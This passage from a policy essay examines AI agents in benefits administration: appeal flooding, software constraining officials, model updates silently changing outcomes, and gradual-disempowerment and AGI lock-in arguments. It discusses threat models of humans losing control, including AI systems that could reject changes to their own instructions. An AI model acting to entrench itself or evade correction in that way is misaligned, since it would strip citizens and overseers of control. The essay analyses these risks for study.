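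Agencies have some legal and financial reasons to keep experienced staff. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) notes that call-centre workers who deal with eligibility for the food aid programme SNAP must be merit system personnel, meaning public employees hired under civil service rules. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if their payment error rate is 6 percent or higher. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes a promising way to lower the rate, in which an experienced reviewer checks a caseworker's decision before the state pays. It says that generative AI's ability to find such errors "remains largely unproven". A state that replaced its reviewers with AI would be taking a considerable financial risk.

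The strongest counterargument is that agents can replace some of the knowledge and flexibility lost with the staff. They can record the reason for each rule before the people who know it leave, and they can follow rough instructions that conventional software can't. But they are a poor fallback when the agent itself has gone wrong.

A small staff could keep an agency in practice at deciding claims by hand. Suppose the heating allowance gets 300,000 new claims a year and staff decide a random 2 percent of them. At an hour each, those 6,000 claims would occupy about four full-time people. They couldn't take over the other 294,000 claims, but they could train others, and the agency could compare their decisions with the AI agent's to regularly estimate the agent's error rate. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly agencies that use AI lose the ability to work by hand, so it is hard to say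 whether 2 percent would be enough.

### Appeals that cost almost nothing to write

A benefit reform usually takes money from some people, and AI makes it cheaper for them to challenge it. They can ask a chatbot to write a complaint, an appeal or a legal claim, which officials or judges then have to read. Opponents can delay the reform if it has to wait for a court to settle those claims.

Governments are already seeing surges in submissions. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible examples from 11 jurisdictions. They call the effect agentic flooding, although they think most of it so far comes from people using language models to write text with little effort. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55 percent more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. In US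 federal courts, the share of cases in which people represent themselves has risen sharply since 2022, and those cases have also become much longer.

Complaints have also grown. England's Housing Ombudsman received about 2,600 in 2022 and just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold over the same period, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Sizov, 2026). A Labour Party official who handles correspondence said AI was involved in half of the emails the party receives, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the newspaper's reporting.

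None of this proves how much of the growth AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the surges, only some of which began around ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Rents, prices and benefit cuts also give people reasons to complain.

Bad filings create extra work. Lawyers and people representing themselves have cited court decisions that don't exist. Someone then has to check the citations, and a judge may have to hold a hearing about sanctions. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research that found the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

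A surge as large as Germany's would quickly build up a backlog. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and used to receive that many. If 1,550 now arrive each month, it will have 6,600 cases waiting after a year, which is more than six months' work. A reformer who needs a ruling on whether the new household test is lawful would have to wait behind those cases unless the court gave theirs priority.

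That delay would often favour existing policy. People who lose a benefit get a letter they can appeal against, while people who would gain from a reform may not know about it yet. But appeals can also push policy towards reform, because thousands of well-written appeals against an unlawful rule make it harder for the agency to treat each one as an isolated mistake. Most people in these surges also seem to want something for themselves, such as a repair or a benefit, rather than to campaign for or against a policy.

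Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most floods of AI-written documents. The quickest way is to make filing harder, for example by charging a fee, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. A fee would also discourage people with little money, including some with a good case against an existing rule. An agency could instead use its own AI agents to group similar appeals, and publish answers to common questions so that fewer people have to appeal. The evidence so far measures how many documents arrive, and includes no case of AI-written appeals or comments delaying or stopping a reform.

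### Software that binds officials without a public rule

US agencies must invite public comment on new rules, but not on internal procedures or general statements of policy, so an agency might avoid the requirement by describing a rule as guidance for its staff. Courts therefore ask whether the document leaves officials free in practice to reach other lawful results, whatever the agency calls it. If it doesn't, a court can treat it as a binding rule and strike it down because the public had no chance to comment.

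In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) argues that mandatory software can have the same effect. State examiners who decide claims for federal disability benefits must use a program called eCAT. It takes them through a series of screens and produces the official explanation of each decision. The Social Security Administration once changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently base a decision on one particular rule, but it did not amend the regulation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement went further when it removed "release" from the recommendations its detention software could make. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

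Removing an option in this way changes policy quickly but can be hard to reverse. If a later government told officers to release more people, the software would still never recommend release until someone restored the option. Courts may not notice what is missing either. If eCAT has no place for a lawful line of reasoning, that reasoning never appears in the explanation that judges review, so they have no reason to ask about it.

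Both tools are conventional software, but an AI agent could constrain officials in a similar way even if they formally made the decisions. Suppose an agent drafts every heating allowance decision, and a caseworker who disagrees has to explain why in writing, as reviewers using SweetREX did when they wanted to keep a regulation. With forty decisions to approve before lunch, she will seldom disagree. That wouldn't prove the agent constrains her, since its drafts might be good. The agency could test this by slipping in some drafts with known errors and counting how many she corrects.

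Agencies can reply that such tools only organise the work and that officials still decide each case. Talbert accepts that most software needs no public procedure. He would require one only for major changes to a tool that meets three conditions: officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, it closes off lawful reasoning across many cases, and it shapes the record judges see. He cites no ruling that applies this test to either program, so it is uncertain whether courts would agree. Like Citron's proposals for public comment, his remedy could slow reform, including a later attempt to restore an option.

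### When an update changes the outcome

AI agents also carry the opposite risk, that policy changes without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the instructions for the heating allowance still don't say how to treat two-weekly pay. The old model spreads the cleaner's wages over the year and refuses her. The supplier replaces it with a better model, which counts the paydays in each month and gives her $600 a year. If 100,000 claimants are in her position, the update costs $60 million a year. If the models had come in the opposite order, all 100,000 claimants would have lost their allowance.

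An agency that changes its AI agent's model or settings to improve service could also change which law the agent applies. No documented case of this in a benefits agency seems to exist, but legal tests show how it could happen. Huang and colleagues gave identical instructions to different versions of the same models. When they switched one small Qwen model to a version that reasons at length before answering, its score on the older cases fell from 29 percent to 2 percent. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason raised its score on those cases from 2 percent to 24 percent.

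A Library of Congress official said at the event Will covered that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment". An agency that rents a model this way benefits from each improvement, but the supplier may decide when the model changes. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, uses only specific models so that it can trust their output, and it monitors them continuously.

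Staying on one version of a model prevents surprises for a while, but suppliers eventually withdraw old models. An agency that has spent a year checking one model against thousands of cases may also be reluctant to repeat the work, and could keep that model as a legacy system long after better ones appear.

Good records make it much easier to switch to a new model. Brookings notes that an automated system can store the facts, the rule and the result of every decision. Before an update, the agency can run last year's claims through the new model and have staff examine any whose results change. For the heating allowance, staff would find 100,000 people who are paid every two weeks, and the minister could then decide how to count that pay.

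## What this implies for gradual disempowerment

An agency whose AI agents decide most claims needs fewer people to carry out its policies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same could happen to whole states, and that a government that no longer needs its citizens will gradually stop serving them, even if no AI system seizes power.

### Why a state might stop needing its citizens

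Their argument about the state has five steps:

1. States depend on their citizens. They need taxes, workers, soldiers and officials, and they need most people to obey the law voluntarily.
2. This dependence has pushed governments to serve people. A government that wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had good reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.
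3. AI could take over much of this work. Taxes would come from AI companies' profits, and machines would replace many soldiers, police and officials.
4. Governments would have reasons to make the switch. It could save money, help them compete with other states and give them staff who never take bribes or question orders.
5. Ignoring citizens would then cost a government less. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

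Elections explicitly help keep a state in line with what people want, while the state's need for their work does so implicitly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the need for work matters more. They add that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a state without this need.

The step about taxes is the easiest to put into numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

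(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. American workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, so α is roughly 0.4. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP. If AI raised α to 0.9, the maximum would fall below 10 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a future to today's rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. Irwin and colleagues add that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on their citizens. The comparison therefore supports a warning about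 lost influence better than one about poverty. Oil money doesn't always lead to that loss, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes wages heavily, so it isn't evidence of what happens when a state no longer needs to.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to prepare by taxing the use of AI models, for example at 10 percent of the price of each use. The tax could replace lost revenue, but it would do little to restore citizens' leverage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, citizens will become more dependent on a state that needs them less.

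### Frozen policy and captured policy

Encoded rules mainly affect the state's dependence on its officials. They also show that disempowerment and status-quo entrenchment are different problems. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let governments put new regulations into effect almost instantly, not to freeze policy. A government could introduce new regulations every week and still ignore what its citizens want.

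It helps to separate three situations:

| Situation | Who can change the policy soon | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nobody | Officials could not safely raise Britain's older benefits in March 2020 |
| Insider-controlled | The people who run the systems or give them orders | Australian officials introduced income averaging without asking parliament |
| Politically open | Citizens, through elections, legislatures and courts | Denmark's parliament voted to make vehicle owners liable for breaches in city zones |

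When policy is frozen, neither the minister nor the claimant can change it. Some people may gain money, as Dutch investors have from the delay to the new wealth tax, but nobody gains the ability to decide. Insider-controlled policy and politically open policy can run on the same software, but they differ in who holds power.

Suppose two countries use the same AI agents to run a heating allowance, and both can change the income limit in an afternoon. In one, a senior official can edit the agents' instructions without telling anyone. In the other, the official needs a regulation before making an edit, the agency publishes every edit, and the legislature's staff can test the result. Citizens have much less influence in the first country, even though the two systems are equally fast.

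Frozen policy can protect people by preserving their existing rights, as the delay to the Medicaid penalties does. For example, a government that wanted to deny the heating allowance to recent immigrants might find that its database doesn't record when anyone arrived. Adding that information could take a year, which would give opponents time to go to court.

But a missing database field would also hold up a supplement for disabled people. Old software makes good and bad policies alike hard to change, and nobody chose which ones. A constitution does this too, but people chose which policies it covers, and it usually includes a procedure for amending them.

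A policy can also move from one situation to another. AI agents that make software easy to edit would unfreeze many policies, but if only the executive can instruct the agents, those policies become insider-controlled. A policy may look frozen when it isn't. If a ministry says the system can't handle an opposition amendment but makes a similar change for its own minister within weeks, the software is probably not the obstacle.

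### Officials who refuse, warn and adapt

Officials give the public some influence because a government relies on them to carry out its orders. They can refuse an order, warn that it is unlawful or adapt it to a case its drafters did not foresee. Australian government lawyers warned about income averaging before Robodebt began, and Colorado caseworkers entered false data to get people the benefits they were due.

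Refusal by officials tends to be a weaker check on a government when a policy needs fewer people to carry it out. Suppose an unlawful policy needs 500 officials, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing publicly or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is more than 99 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If five engineers with AI agents could run the same policy, the chance would be only about 5 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another. Objections can also fail to stop a policy for years, as happened in Robodebt.

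Officials' discretion does not belong to the public. The Dutch official who refused a grant to a student he had seen arrive by car was not elected, and officials can also obstruct a reform that voters chose. The sociologist Max Weber thought that bureaucracy brought efficiency and equal treatment but trapped people in an "iron cage" of rules. Mökander and Schroeder, who discuss his view, are less pessimistic because a state that works well can also leave people freer to live as they like.

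They also see a democratic advantage in using AI to design policy, because a government has to state its goal explicitly before a computer can pursue it, which lets people debate it. This only helps if the government publishes the goal, and the cabinet proposal for Robodebt did not even mention income averaging.

Courts, legislatures and elections can change a rule for everyone, which a caseworker can't. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled against a national tax, and a judge in Boston struck down part of the Medicaid rules. American voters have just given control of Congress to a party that wants to reverse the Medicaid changes.

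Legislatures, courts and ombudsmen still need information from inside the government. Officials misled Australia's Ombudsman, which then concluded that Robodebt was operating lawfully. A court has to wait until somebody brings a case, and a claimant who doesn't know how the agency counted her pay may never bring one. Elections are even less precise, since voters choose between governments every few years on hundreds of issues at once, and the treatment of fortnightly pay will rarely decide the result. If officials no longer see ordinary cases, legislatures and courts will need their own way to inspect the automated systems.

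*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how a ruler can keep the formal right to decide while real power moves to whoever selects the information and drafts the decisions. After a rebellion in the eighth century, China's Tang emperors found the regular bureaucracy too slow and sent military orders through court eunuchs. The eunuchs began as messengers but came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and therefore which problems he treated as urgent. An AI agent that summarises thousands of appeals for a minister would have a similar influence on what she notices, even if nobody intended it to.

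Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after accounting for the growth of AI. These governments may deal with failures internally before the public hears of them, or they may have fewer failures. We can't tell which from public incident records alone.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

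In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) agrees that states could lose their incentive to serve ordinary citizens but doubts that everybody would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, the people who lead governments and AI companies should be able to see the danger and protect their own position. Human owners of capital would still collect its income, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

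The difference between these outcomes may not matter much to most people. If a few dozen people ran a country through AI systems, insiders would control national policy. The difference matters more for choosing a remedy. Rules about who may instruct the government's AI agents directly address the danger of concentrated power, but they would not be enough if leaders could also lose control of their institutions, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible.

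Davidson also argues that it could be a mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent and better motivated than people. He suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests, which might solve many oversight problems. Kulveit and colleagues similarly propose AI delegates that would speak for people in processes too fast for them to follow. A benefit claimant's delegate might read the agency's published instructions and point out that they miscount her pay.

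Davidson also objects that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help. The time available depends on how quickly governments can put a response into effect. Suppose a harm doubles every two years. If a legislature takes a year to pass a remedy and the agency takes four more to implement it, the harm will be almost six times as large when the remedy takes effect. If the agency needs only six months, the harm will be less than twice as large. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when government systems are fast and answer to legislatures and courts than when they are slow.

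Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual decline treat people as onlookers. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as including feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leaving out feedback that slows it, such as strikes, protests and political movements. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to labour unions that now bargain over AI. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow.

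He also argues that countries will follow different paths because their institutions differ, which casts doubt on the prediction that disempowerment would be global. The tax agencies of New Zealand and the Netherlands, for example, both depended on obsolete software but now differ greatly in how fast they can carry out reforms. But these differences don't guarantee that the more democratic arrangement will spread. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that limit AI to preserve human influence could fall behind economically, and that the most powerful states would then be those whose citizens have the least influence.

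*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies more simply that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Legally, they probably will, but the dispute is about how much that power will achieve once governments need citizens less. Existing voting rights can't settle that question.

### Institutions that never change

Legacy systems last because they are hard to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) consider institutions that could last far longer because AI systems would actively maintain them. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years.

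Past governments have fallen because rulers died, supporters rebelled, other states invaded or new technology changed what people valued. AI officials need not die, and if engineers could reliably give them the institution's goals, these officials would have no reason to rebel. The institution could store exact copies of the original systems and consult them whenever a new situation arose.

A majority vote among several AI systems could also correct random mistakes. If each of five systems independently misjudged 1 percent of cases, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of the same model would share many mistakes, so Finnveden and colleagues propose using systems with slightly different backgrounds.

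They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. Their main scenario needs a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set it up and let it defend itself. They also think some stability could be good. For example, an institution might permanently protect basic rights and leave everything else to democratic votes.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by AGI among several developments that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects. However, its author is not very confident that these developments will happen.

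Old government software is poor evidence for any of this, because agencies eventually have to replace it. An institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe would keep its goals while replacing its own parts. A closer small-scale comparison would be an agency whose AI agents could reject changes to their own instructions, but none of the agencies discussed so far has given its software that authority.

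Policy could also stop changing because people stop wanting anything different. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who consult one AI system that has learned from their opinions. They take its answers as independent evidence, so each person unknowingly counts their own opinion twice, and the AI system then learns from the reinforced opinions. With *N* − 1 people, the group settles on a false belief if:

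(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives each person's opinion and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI system's, where 1 means as much as their own. With 100 people, setting both weights slightly above 0.1 is enough. The model leaves out things that could break the loop, such as fact-checking, and people may trust a source less when it merely averages the opinions of a large crowd.

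The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 users. On morality, politics and religion, messages to GPT-4 became less varied over the year, while messages to GPT-3.5 became more varied. Variety tended to turn downward when a new version of a model arrived, but the researchers aren't certain why. They studied beliefs rather than institutions, so their results don't show that any policy has become harder to change. The results matter here because policy that is open to political change is worth much less if citizens have stopped forming their own views about it.

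### What a delay of a few years can prove

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet this standard if people can still overrule the AI, replace it or reform the institution that uses it.

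None of the nine attempted policy changes compared earlier comes close to meeting that standard. Australia stopped averaging incomes, Colorado corrected its rules, and Dutch legislators are still rewriting their wealth tax. Even the people Britain excluded from the extra £20 could challenge the decision in court.

These outcomes are only mildly reassuring, because every one of these governments still needed its citizens' taxes and its officials' work, and we can't infer from them what would happen without that dependence. They are more useful for testing single steps of the argument. Robodebt, for instance, supports the claim that a government can run an unlawful policy on a larger scale when fewer officials handle the cases, but it is very weak evidence about whether a whole society could permanently lose control.

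Losing the means of recovery one by one would be more alarming than longer delays. For example, an agency might lose the last staff who could decide claims by hand, then sign a contract that lets only the supplier change the AI agent, and finally persuade a court that nobody can reconstruct the agent's reasons. Longer delays alone wouldn't add much to the risk of gradual disempowerment, because a society can still recover from a ten-year delay if voters, courts and engineers can eventually force the reform through.

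### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in making policy and applying law, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. For encoded rules, governments could measure more specific things:

| Measure | Citizens are keeping control | Citizens are losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Time from enactment or judgment to effect | It falls for changes that legislatures and courts order | It falls only for changes that ministers want |
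| Who can inspect the code and instructions | Auditors, courts and legislators' staff can test them | Only the agency or its supplier can |
| Who can order a change | The law says who, and the agency publishes each change | Insiders can change outcomes without a formal decision |
| Time from first warning to correction | It falls | It rises |
| Ability to decide cases by hand | Staff could keep urgent payments going | Nobody remembers how |
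| Share of state revenue from taxes on work | It stays fairly steady | It keeps falling |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. If an agency receives fewer warnings, it may be making fewer mistakes, or it may have fewer staff who would notice them. Independent experts could check which is true by reviewing a random sample of decisions every year. A fall in the share of government revenue that comes from taxing work could also reflect an ordinary tax reform, so it is stronger evidence when the other signs appear too.

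Averages can also hide a shift of power. Suppose an agency makes ten changes a year, eight for ministers and two for courts, and each used to take 24 months. After it adopts AI agents, ministers' changes take 2 months and court-ordered ones take 22. The average falls from 24 months to 6, but people who win in court wait almost as long as before. Agencies should therefore publish these times separately for ministers, legislatures and courts, and compare changes of similar difficulty.
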